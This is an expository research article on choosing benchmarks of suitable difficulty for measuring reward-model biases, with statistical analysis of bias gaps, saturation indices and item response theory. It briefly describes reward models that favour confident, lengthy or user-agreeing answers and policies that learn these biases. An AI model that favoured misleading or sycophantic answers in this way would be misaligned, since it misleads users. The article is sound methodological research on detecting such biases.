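# Choosing benchmarks that stay informative for studying reward-model bias

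## Reward models and the problem of picking a test task

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these numbers to train their models and to choose among the answers the models produce. They build most reward models by taking an existing language model and replacing its final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single score. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model therefore inherits the original model's internal representations, which shape how it scores responses.

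Reward models make systematic mistakes. Some give higher scores to long answers, some to confident ones, and some to answers that agree with what the user believes. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes the general pattern as high scores for answers that look good but mislead or otherwise poorly serve the user. A language model trained with such a reward model learns its mistakes, and attempts to correct them can backfire. In an experiment from *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a penalty on length shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model overconfident, and its factual accuracy fell.

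To measure such a fault, researchers need test questions with known answers. Only some sets of questions are suitable for also studying how the fault relates to the reward model's ability to recognise a right answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives a short rule for choosing a suitable set.

### How a reward model learns its scores

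The training data are pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, and a person, an automatic check or another language model has marked one of them as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a widely used test for reward models, follow the standard way of turning such pairs into scores, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depends on their scores $r$:

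$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

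over all pairs. If the chosen response leads by three points, this loss is about 0.05. If it trails by three points, the loss is about 3.05, and the weights move accordingly.

A reward model's loss has no term for whether an answer is true. If labellers tend to choose confident answers, confidence predicts the label, so the model lowers its loss by scoring confident answers higher. Most of the biases that researchers study could have arisen this way.

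The formula also uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change no probability, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. The useful measure is the reward margin, the score of the reference answer minus the score of an alternative. Each model's margins are in its own units, so their sizes can't be compared directly across models. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between chosen and rejected responses of 10.7 points for one reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) and 2.8 points for another (from the Allen Institute for AI). The first model's gap was nearly four times as large, but its accuracy was only 5.6 percentage points higher (85.4% compared with 79.8%).

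### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the human judge. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores the responses, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The training objective usually also penalises the policy for drifting too far from its starting point.

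The other main use, best-of-N, doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the response with the highest score. Malik and colleagues, for instance, generated 16 responses per prompt with one language model and used each of 113 reward models to select one from the same 16.

Best-of-N sampling and RLHF both turn a bias in the reward model's scores into a bias in the output. In best-of-N, this happens immediately, because a feature that raises a response's score also makes that response more likely to be selected. RLHF gradually trains the policy to produce the feature unprompted.

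### Accuracy and bias in one small example

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the reward model scores the reference answer above every alternative. Random scoring gets 50% of items right with one alternative and 25% with three.

A reward model is biased if its scores systematically depend on a feature that should not affect them. The example in the table uses an invented reward model and the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The hedged wording comes from Fein and colleagues' tests.

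| Response | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The answer is Canberra. | 2.1 |
| The answer is Sydney. | 1.2 |
| I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra. | 0.4 |
| I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney. | −0.6 |

The reward model scores Canberra, the correct answer, 0.9 higher than Sydney when both answers are plain, and it also scores Canberra higher when both are hedged. But if only the correct answer is hedged, the margin is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, and best-of-N with those two candidates would return Sydney. This happens because a hedge lowers the score by about 1.7 points, while being correct raises it by only about 0.9.

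A hedge may reasonably affect an answer's score, since a user is better off with a plain right answer than with a hedged one. Fein and colleagues therefore rank the answers from best to worst as plain right, hedged right, hedged wrong and plain wrong. The invented model breaks this ranking by putting the plain wrong answer second. One example proves little, so researchers compare accuracy over thousands of questions with and without the hedge. The drop in accuracy is the bias gap, which averaged 22.6 percentage points for the five reward models in the paper.

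This ranking applies only to an unbiased reward model that has some capability on the task. If the scores carry no information about which city is right, it is much less clear what the ideal ranking would be or what a departure from it would mean, so the definition of the bias presupposes a suitable task.

### The selection rule

Fein and colleagues used four sets of questions for most of their tests: PlausibleQA, BigBench, GSM8K-MC and MMLU. They chose these because current reward models "achieve non-trivial performance on these tasks without saturating them". A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest attainable accuracy that it no longer separates them. They say this choice lets them study how biases relate to accuracy, and two of their experiments depend on this directly. In the hedging experiment, they look separately at questions the reward model gets right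 and questions it gets wrong. In an experiment on agreement with the user, they keep only questions the reward model gets right when the user has offered no opinion.

All four sets are multiple-choice, or become so:

- **PlausibleQA.** Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful*, took 10,000 short factual questions from older collections and had a language model write ten wrong answers to each, with a rating of how believable each one is. (For the capital of the United States, New York is a more believable mistake than Memphis.) Fein and colleagues keep the three most believable wrong answers.
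- **BigBench.** This is a large and very mixed collection of tasks for language models. Fein and colleagues use the 18 multiple-choice tasks from its reduced version, BigBench-lite.
- **GSM8K-MC.** Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, turned the grade-school word problems of GSM8K into four-option questions, with wrong options from the actual errors of 60 language models.
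- **MMLU.** Its four-option exam questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

The sets differ greatly in size. Fein and colleagues list 738 test questions for PlausibleQA, 5,567 for BigBench, 7,468 for GSM8K-MC and 13,542 for MMLU, so in any figure that pools the questions, MMLU makes up about half of them and PlausibleQA under 3%. The GSM8K-MC count is odd because the paper describes an evaluation on the test split, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the test split has 1,319 questions and the training split has 7,468. Fein and colleagues may have swapped the two splits or reported the wrong number. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check which.

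A footnote adds that the criteria rule out common benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry questions that specialists wrote to be difficult for non-specialists even with a search engine. Fein and colleagues give no reason for the exclusion in the main text or the appendices, and they report no reward-model accuracy on GPQA and no numerical threshold for "non-trivial" or for saturation. A benchmark can fail the criteria by being too hard or too easy. GPQA was probably excluded as too hard for reward models, since the largest models in the study have about eight billion parameters and give a score without first writing out any reasoning. This inference can be checked against measured accuracies, because Preference Proxy Evaluations, another test of reward models, includes GPQA among its sources of right and wrong answers.

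### What the rule leaves open

The paper's tables break the biases down by dataset but don't list the plain accuracies on which the rule rests. Two of the tables allow a rough estimate of each reward model's average plain accuracy. One gives the rate at which hedged right answers beat plain wrong ones on each dataset, and the other gives the average penalty for hedging. If the penalty is simply the difference from plain accuracy, adding it to the average rate gives about 76% for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 75% for the Allen Institute model, 73% for Skywork-Llama-8B and 59% for the small Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The fifth model, which OpenAssistant released in 2023 and built on an older language model called DeBERTa, comes out at about 50%, the chance level for a choice between two answers.

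On average, four of the five models seem to meet the rule, one of them only narrowly, and DeBERTa does not. Fein and colleagues note that DeBERTa also scored 49.5% in a separate two-way test on GSM8K answers of ordinary length. The phrase "current reward models" is imprecise for a selection rule, since a task that suits an eight-billion-parameter model may be uninformative about a weaker one in the same table.

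Statistical significance is not much help in setting a lower limit on how well a reward model must score for a benchmark to be useful. On 13,542 four-option questions, a score of 26% is more than two standard errors above chance, yet a reward model with that score can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The upper limit is just as vague, since nobody can say when scores are saturated without knowing the highest achievable score.

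A benchmark's difficulty for ordinary language models does not reliably predict its difficulty for reward models, because much depends on how a model is allowed to answer. When Zhang and colleagues made language models choose a letter without writing out any working, the best of them got 61.1% on grade-school arithmetic problems. Reward models that score in a single pass are similarly unable to write out their working. Scores also depend on the underlying language model. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues got 71.6% from a reward model built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, known for its mathematics, and 69.9% from one built on a Llama model ten times the size.

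This dependence also limits how long any benchmark stays useful. The best language model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, and by mid-2024 several scored about 88%. If reward models improve along with the language models they start from, as the mathematics results suggest, questions that suit them in 2026 will eventually stop doing so, and the rule gives no way to predict when.

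## Why a bias test needs a task between chance and ceiling

Suppose a reward model compares the right answer to each question with one wrong answer. Its reward margins will be large on easy questions and small or negative on hard ones. As a simple illustration, let them follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The reward model is right whenever the margin is above zero, so its accuracy is

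$$A = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. Now change something irrelevant, for instance by hedging the right answers, and let this lower every margin by half a standard deviation. Accuracy falls to $\Phi(\mu/\sigma - 0.5)$, and the difference is the bias gap.

| Mean margin | Plain accuracy | Accuracy with the bias | Bias gap (points) | Questions needed to expect six flips |
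| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 | about 1,200 |
| 2σ | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 | about 140 |
| σ | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | about 40 |
| 0.5σ | 69.1% | 50.0% | 19.1 | about 30 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 | about 30 |

The bias is the same in every row. It turns a right answer into a wrong one only if the margin without the bias is between 0 and 0.5σ. At a mean of zero, 19% of the questions fall in that range. At a mean of 3σ, almost all of them are above it.

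The last column comes from the sign test, which checks whether flips are more than noise. The test excludes questions whose outcome stayed the same and calculates how likely such a lopsided split would be if flips in both directions were equally common. In this model all flips go from right to wrong, so five flips give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, which misses the usual 5% threshold, and six give 0.031. With enough questions to expect six flips, the chance of getting at least six is not much better than even. An 80% chance requires about 1,600 questions at 3σ and a little over 50 at σ.

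A very large benchmark can partly make up for saturation. Even at 3σ, a researcher could expect about 66 flips with the 13,542 questions from MMLU, but only between three and four with the 738 from PlausibleQA.

Real data also contain flips in the other direction, which raises the number of flips needed to detect a bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses a sign test to check whether language models that compare two responses favour the one they read first. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024) and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 of 29 (p = 0.458). The second result is consistent with either no bias or a substantial one, and 29 questions are too few to tell which.

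There is some evidence that real flips are more common where the margin is small. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed 15 language models the same answers in different orders and found that the effect of order depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers. Part of this result comes from their measure, because they estimate quality from the judges' own verdicts and count contradictory verdicts as ties, which by itself pushes the estimated gap towards zero. But they also found more order effects in cases where the judges disagreed with one another, which is harder to explain that way.

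### The same bias looks smaller on an easier task

Psychologists have found the same curve in the truth effect, which is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed two earlier experiments with almost the same model as the one used here. Each statement has a hidden plausibility, repetition adds something to it, and a normal curve turns the sum into a probability of answering "true". The effect in percentage points was usually largest for ambiguous statements, but repetition could still have added the same amount of hidden plausibility to every statement.

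Suppose several reward models have an identical bias of 0.5σ but plain accuracies from 70% to 99.9%. Their bias gaps would shrink from 19 points to half a point as accuracy rose, so the more accurate models would wrongly appear much less biased. Aktepe and Heck repeat an older, purely arithmetical warning that two proportions averaging 90% can differ by at most 20 points, and two averaging 99% by at most 2 points. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates the general problem with an example about memory. Two influences whose effects on memory strength add up can seem to interact in recall rates, so recall can fall at different speeds even when memory fades at the same speed.

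In principle, a researcher can correct for the curve by converting accuracies back into standard deviations. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1.0σ and 69.1% becomes 0.5σ, and the difference between them is the 0.5σ bias. Near the ceiling, the conversion is too unstable to help. On 1,000 questions, no errors converts to infinity, one error to 3.09σ, and three errors to 2.75σ, so going from one error to three looks like a bias of about a third of a standard deviation.

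A bias that raises margins is even harder to detect there. At 3σ, an upward shift of the same size lifts accuracy from 99.87% to 99.98%, so the expected number of flips reaches six only with more than 5,000 questions.

### At chance there is no knowledge to override

The hedging penalty is most visible on tasks close to chance, and the gap in the table is widest, at 19.7 points, when plain accuracy is about 60%. But at a mean margin of zero, the right answer has no average advantage over the wrong one. The fall from 50% to 30.9% then shows that the reward model penalises hedging, which a researcher could also learn from pairs of wrong answers. Testing whether the penalty outweighs the model's recognition of a right answer requires a task on which the model has some recognition. The DeBERTa reward model tested by Fein and colleagues, for example, strongly preferred long answers on arithmetic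 problems where it was otherwise at chance.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) studies social preferences such as stereotyping. It similarly restricts its detailed analysis to five strong reward models because a weak model's failures would reflect a general lack of ability.

Item response theory, which estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of questions together, allows a more exact statement. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version in which one question provides this much information about a model's ability:

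$$I = a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Information peaks at $p$ = 50% and is about 185 times smaller at 99.9%, the top row of the table.

This version of the formula assumes that a model with no ability would get 0%, but on a two-way comparison it would get 50%. Adding the chance floor moves the peak to an accuracy of about 81% for two options, or about 68% for four, and makes the information at chance zero. The best accuracy for measuring ability is therefore higher than the best for seeing a bias, so a study of how ability and bias are related needs a compromise. Between 70% and 90% accuracy on two-way comparisons, a question keeps at least three quarters of its peak information about ability, and a bias of 0.5σ still produces a gap of more than 11 points.

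### Lucky answers among the "known" ones

Low accuracy also spoils any analysis restricted to questions the reward model "knows". Suppose it knows a share $k$ of a set of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest. Then

$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad k = \frac{4A-1}{3}$$

On four-option questions, a model with 30% accuracy can solve 6.7% of the questions and guesses another 23.3% correctly, so about 78% of its correct answers are lucky. At 80% accuracy, about 8% are. With only two options, a quarter of the correct answers are lucky even at 80% accuracy.

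This correction has several forms. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand audiovisual art, reports $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the chance level. This is the formula for $k$ with any number of options. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows scoring schemes from education, including one that gives a point for a right answer and subtracts $1/(n-1)$ for a wrong one, where $n$ is the number of options. A random guess then earns zero on average, and a model that answers every question again averages $k$.

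These corrections fix the total, but they don't identify which answers were lucky, and that matters when a researcher has to select questions. Fein and colleagues exclude the questions a reward model gets wrong from their test of agreement with the user, because agreeing with a mistaken user is more defensible when the model was already unsure. This filter works well when accuracy is high, but when accuracy is low it mostly keeps questions on which the model had no real preference.

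Suppose a reward model favours a user's wrong suggestion on 10% of the questions it can answer reliably and on 60% of those it got right by chance. At 80% accuracy, the filtered test gives a rate of 14%. At 30% accuracy it gives 49%, although the model's behaviour on each kind of question is unchanged. Fein and colleagues report that DeBERTa favoured the user's wrong answer on 63% of its filtered questions, compared with 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. DeBERTa's accuracy is close to chance, so it probably got most of its filtered questions right by luck. The 63% is therefore weak evidence that a user's suggestion changes its preference on questions it can answer reliably.

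Counting flips in only one direction creates a related problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models that write out their reasoning, counts a trial as a bias-induced failure if a previously correct answer becomes wrong, but ignores changes from wrong to right. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions, and guesses afresh when the prompt changes, would go from right to wrong on 18.75% of trials without any bias. It would go from wrong to right equally often, so a sign test, which counts both directions, would correctly detect no bias.

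One remedy is to repeat each question. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser choosing among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times in a row. Reward models normally give the same text the same score every time, so repeating a question unchanged adds no information. Rewording the question or replacing the wrong answers would help, though the resulting trials would not be independent. Filtering by a minimum reward margin takes less work, but it removes the questions with margins near zero, which are the ones where the bias changes the outcome.

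### Why not use the reward margins themselves?

A researcher could avoid many of these difficulties by measuring how far the scores move instead of which answer wins. On a saturated task, the margins still fall by 0.5σ. Even if the fall varied between questions with a standard deviation of σ, about 30 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it, whatever the accuracy, compared with the 1,600 questions the sign test needed at 3σ.

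*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on this idea. It defines the effect of an attribute, such as length or sentiment, as the average change in reward when only that attribute changes, so it needs no right answers. A language model rewrites each response to add or remove the attribute, then rewrites the result to reverse that change. Because the model tends to fix other things too, *RATE* compares the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing the first with the original. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. A review that started with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. The first rewrite, which did not start with a vowel, scored −5.6, and the second, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have attributed the two-point difference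 to the vowel, when it came from the typos.

Margins also capture an effect that accuracy misses. When a policy has mastered a task, most of its candidates are correct, so a penalty on hedging determines which of them best-of-N returns, and accuracy barely changes. A saturated task is therefore good for testing whether a reward model pushes a policy towards a certain style, and arguably better than a hard one.

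An average change in margin doesn't show whether a bias makes wrong answers score higher than right ones. A fall in margin from 3σ to 2.5σ is the same size as a fall from 0.3σ to −0.2σ, but only the second makes the reward model prefer the wrong answer. Measuring the shift on easy questions and subtracting it from the margins on hard ones assumes that the feature changes the margin by the same amount on both, which is part of what a study of bias and accuracy is meant to test. Reber and colleagues also note that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity carries over to a language model trained with it.

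The case for medium difficulty still holds, but it is narrower than the table suggests because it applies only to studies of whether a bias overrides knowledge. In those studies, it makes sense to record both margins and accuracy on the same questions. Margins show how far the bias shifts the scores, and accuracy shows how often that shift is enough to change which answer the model prefers.

### What the model assumes

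The most doubtful assumption is that the bias shifts scores equally on all questions. In the hedging experiment by Fein and colleagues, the Allen Institute's reward model preferred the plain version of the right answer to the hedged version on nearly all GSM8K-MC questions, both when it had ranked the plain answers correctly (99.9%) and when it had not (99.6%). On PlausibleQA, it did so on 84.6% of the questions it had ranked correctly but only 23.5% of the others. On those others, hedging usually raised the right answer's score, so assuming a single shift for all questions would be badly wrong.

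Assuming normally distributed margins is convenient, but the assumption can fail on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. The five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined in detail averaged 70% to 75% on ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. That average suggests medium difficulty, but the models scored between 84% and 98% on three parts and between 42% and 56% on a fourth, and their scores on a fifth varied widely. If half the questions in a benchmark have a mean margin of 3σ and half have a mean of zero, overall accuracy is 75%, and a bias of 0.5σ opens a gap of 10 points, nearly all of it from the half at chance. If the margins followed a single bell curve, the same bias would open a gap of 18 points at the same overall accuracy. A researcher should therefore check accuracy by subject or question type before trusting the average.

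The guessing formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses, and that its guesses are independent and spread evenly across the options. But a reward model that can rule out two of four options guesses correctly 50% of the time, and those correct answers reflect partial knowledge. Believable wrong answers can also pull a model's score below chance. One of the five models scored 42% on the two-way utilitarianism questions in ETHICS, for which the formula would give a negative value for knowledge. The 78% figure is best read as a rough indication of how large the problem is.

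### Restricted range

Both extremes also weaken correlations between bias and accuracy. A correlation shrinks if one of the quantities hardly varies in the sample, an effect that statisticians call restricted range. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, a full-range correlation $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the spread that remains, as a fraction of the original standard deviation. Across 24 reward models, from below chance to the top of the leaderboard, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a correlation of 0.80 between scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and accuracy on their own tasks. With a quarter of that spread, the formula gives about 0.32. (Theirs is a rank correlation, so this is only approximate.) In a sample of five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Samples of leading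 models easily end up in this position, since according to Fein and colleagues the top five on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard are only about five points apart.

The choice of benchmark alone can restrict the range of accuracies. Two reward models with mean margins of 0.5σ and 1.5σ are 24 points apart in accuracy. With margins of 2.5σ and 3.5σ, they are only 0.6 points apart despite the same difference in ability, and sampling error on 1,000 questions can easily hide much of that gap. Adding very weak models to the sample widens the range again, but the correlation may then mostly reflect the difference between models that can do the task and models that can't.

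## Measuring how hard a benchmark is for a given set of reward models

Fein and colleagues' rule is to select benchmarks that reward models can partly do and have not saturated, but it includes no way to measure either condition. Saturation is easier to measure, because it can be estimated from the top scores on a leaderboard and the number of questions. Measuring how hard each question is takes more data, namely a table of which models got which questions right.

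### A saturation index from five scores

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark stagnated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated only if those scores are also close to the ceiling. New kinds of models or a better way of running the test may still separate the scores on a stagnated benchmark.

Their index uses the scores of the five best models, written as fractions from the highest, $s_1$, to the lowest, $s_5$. The first step is to estimate how large a gap between $s_1$ and $s_5$ could arise by chance with $n$ questions:

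$$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

The second step divides the actual gap by this standard error, and the third turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

An index near 1 means the differences among the five scores are within the noise. Akhtar and colleagues sort the index values into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high (above 0.9).

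The exponent $\alpha$ is unusual. With $\alpha = 1$, the first formula is the ordinary standard error of a difference between two independent scores. The default, $\alpha = 0.5$, replaces the number of questions with its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the real counts, the largest benchmarks would have had such small standard errors that they looked unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

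The five best scores that Malik and colleagues report on RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 questions, are 84.1, 82.1, 80.5, 80.0 and 79.5%. The gap between first and fifth is 4.6 points.

| α | Effective number of questions | Standard error (points) | R | Index | Bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 54.5 | 0.08 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 43 | 8.3 | 0.55 | 0.73 | high |
| 1 | 1,865 | 1.3 | 3.65 | 0.000002 | very low |

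A lead of 4.6 points amounts to two questions on a 43-question test, which could easily be luck, but about 86 questions on a 1,865-question test. The default setting treats the 1,865-question benchmark as if it had only 43 questions, and that alone produces the verdict "high". A small change in $\alpha$ is enough to change the verdict, which becomes "moderate" at $\alpha = 0.52$, "low" at 0.68 and "very low" at 0.86.

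Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity on their own data. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 left the ranking of benchmarks largely intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. The index is therefore usable for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are, but much less so for deciding whether a given benchmark is saturated.

The bins also fit poorly with the usual significance test, which counts a gap as real if $R$ is above 1.96. That threshold corresponds to an index of about 0.02, near the bottom of the "low" bin. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, has an $R$ of 1.23 at the default setting. Its top five scores therefore don't differ significantly, yet the paper classifies it as having low saturation and strong discriminative power. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores lie between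 98.2 and 99.2%. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 lowers its index from 0.92 to 0.14, which is also "low", although $R$ is only 1.4. For a study with its own set of reward models, it is simpler to skip the bins, calculate $R$ with the actual number of questions and compare it with 1.96.

### Corrections for RewardBench 2

Even with the real $n$, the formula is only approximate here. The overall score on RewardBench 2 is an unweighted average over six domains that range from 102 to 495 questions, so a question in a smaller domain counts for more. Combining the sampling error from each domain for the first and fifth models gives a standard error of about 1.5 points instead of 1.3, as if the benchmark had around 1,240 equally weighted questions. This calculation treats the smallest domain's score as a plain accuracy, which is only approximately true. $R$ drops from 3.6 to 3.0, which doesn't change the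 conclusion.

A second correction works in the opposite direction. All models answer the same questions, and if they tend to fail on the same ones, the difference between two scores is less noisy than the formula assumes. A researcher who has the individual answers can avoid this issue with the sign test from the previous section.

The choice of models matters as much as the formula. Three of the top five on RewardBench 2 are language models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges. Without such models, the five best scores range from 84.1% down to 76.5%, and the index at the default setting falls from 0.73 ("high") to 0.45 ("moderate"), even though the questions are the same. A study of five related eight-billion-parameter reward models, or of one strong model and four weak ones, would get yet another value.

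The index also contains no term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues substitute the best observed score, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition, and the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. For example, they report an index of 0.99 for LiveBench, a regularly refreshed mixture of tasks, where the top models cluster near 79%, and they describe this as stagnation.

RewardBench 2's domain scores help to tell the two apart. Among the 21 best models that Malik and colleagues list, the five highest scores for recognising on-topic answers run from 96.6 to 98.4%, and the gap isn't significant on 495 questions ($R$ = 1.8). That domain is close to saturated for these models. The five highest scores for following precise instructions run from 54.4 to 66.3%, so the benchmark has both questions of the kind a bias study needs and questions it should avoid.

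A benchmark with a high index can still be useful for such a study. If five reward models all score exactly 75%, the index is 1, but a bias could flip many of each model's correct answers. The benchmark is suitable for measuring bias within each model, but not for relating bias to accuracy across models, because their accuracies are all the same. A benchmark with a low index may separate the models well but be less suitable for measuring bias within each one, because most of them can score close to chance.

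### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, including the first RewardBench. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of them, including 14 where it was at least 0.9. To find which properties go with saturation, they used a regression to predict the index from age, number of questions, popularity, format and several other features. Age and size had the most consistent effects, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so.

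The index depends partly on benchmark size. A larger $n$ shrinks the standard error, so the same five scores give a lower index. If RewardBench 2 had four times as many questions and the scores stayed the same, its index would fall from 0.73 to 0.54. The lower index reflects a real advantage of large benchmarks, which can resolve smaller differences, but it isn't evidence that their questions stay difficult for longer.

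The regression makes the evidence on age look stronger than it is. Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. The regression explained 88% of the variation in the index, but it used many predictors for only 60 benchmarks, so the fit may not hold for other benchmarks.

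Age also distorts several comparisons between types of benchmark. English-only benchmarks looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were older, averaging 48.9 months compared with 32.9. Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong labels or leaked questions, were also more saturated and older (51.5 months compared with 30.9). Older benchmarks have had more time to saturate and to attract scrutiny.

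Expert curation seems to slow saturation. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, still separated the top models after years of use. This result is tentative because the average age of benchmarks also differed between types of curation.

Answer format made no reliable difference between the 28 closed-format benchmarks (such as multiple choice) and the 31 open-ended ones, so multiple choice doesn't appear to make a benchmark stop being informative sooner. Building questions from templates and keeping the test set private also made no reliable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

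The 60 indices mostly describe language models answering questions, so they are little help in judging how hard the same questions are for a reward model that has to score the answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *RewardBench* lists the first RewardBench as saturated, and the same database lists its successor, RewardBench 2 by Malik and colleagues, as not saturated. The database also has the individual responses of 188 models to 1,824 RewardBench 2 questions, which can be used to measure the difficulty of each question.

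### Difficulty and discrimination of single questions

Item response theory starts from a table with one row per model and one column per question, filled with ones for right answers and zeros for wrong ones. The version that Hofmann and colleagues use has two parameters per question. It gives the probability of a right answer as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the question's difficulty and $a$ its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and $a$ controls how steeply the chance rises as ability increases. Fitting the model means finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the whole table at once.

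The information formula from the previous section, $a^2p(1-p)$, therefore reaches its maximum of $a^2/4$ where difficulty matches ability. The standard error of the estimate of $\theta$ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions asked.

The invented examples below show how this affects which questions to choose. One reward model has an ability of 0.5 and a stronger one has 2.5.

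| Question | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of a right answer (ability 0.5) | Information (ability 0.5) | Information (ability 2.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.5 | −2.0 | 98% | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| D | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| E | 2.0 | 1.2 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.26 |

For the weaker model, E is the best question, followed by B. E is somewhat too hard for it, but E's high discrimination outweighs this. C has exactly the right difficulty but is less useful than A, which the model almost always gets right. For the stronger model, D is the best question. A researcher would need about 42 questions like B and E, or nearly 500 like A, to estimate the weaker model's ability with a standard error of 0.2.

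A bias study should aim slightly lower than this. The previous section put the best compromise for two-way comparisons at an accuracy between 70% and 90%, including the 50% a model would get by guessing. With that floor added to the formula and a discrimination of 1.5, a model with an ability of 0.5 reaches that accuracy at difficulties between about −0.4 and 0.8. That range includes B and excludes A, D and E. For the stronger model, both ends of the range are two higher.

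### Fitting the parameters

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that a question's estimated difficulty drifts towards minus infinity if every model passes it and towards plus infinity if every model fails it. The estimated discrimination also grows without limit when a question perfectly separates the strong models from the weak ones. Assumptions about plausible values, called priors, keep these estimates finite, but their size is then determined by the priors rather than the data.

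*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) first drops questions that models get right more than 95% of the time on average, and those whose results barely correlate with the models' total scores (a correlation below 0.1). But *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared several filters, including windows on the average pass rate, and found that some narrow ones left too few questions for the fitted model to beat a simple baseline on held-out data. A very low or negative correlation can also indicate a wrong label, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies item response theory to benchmark faults.

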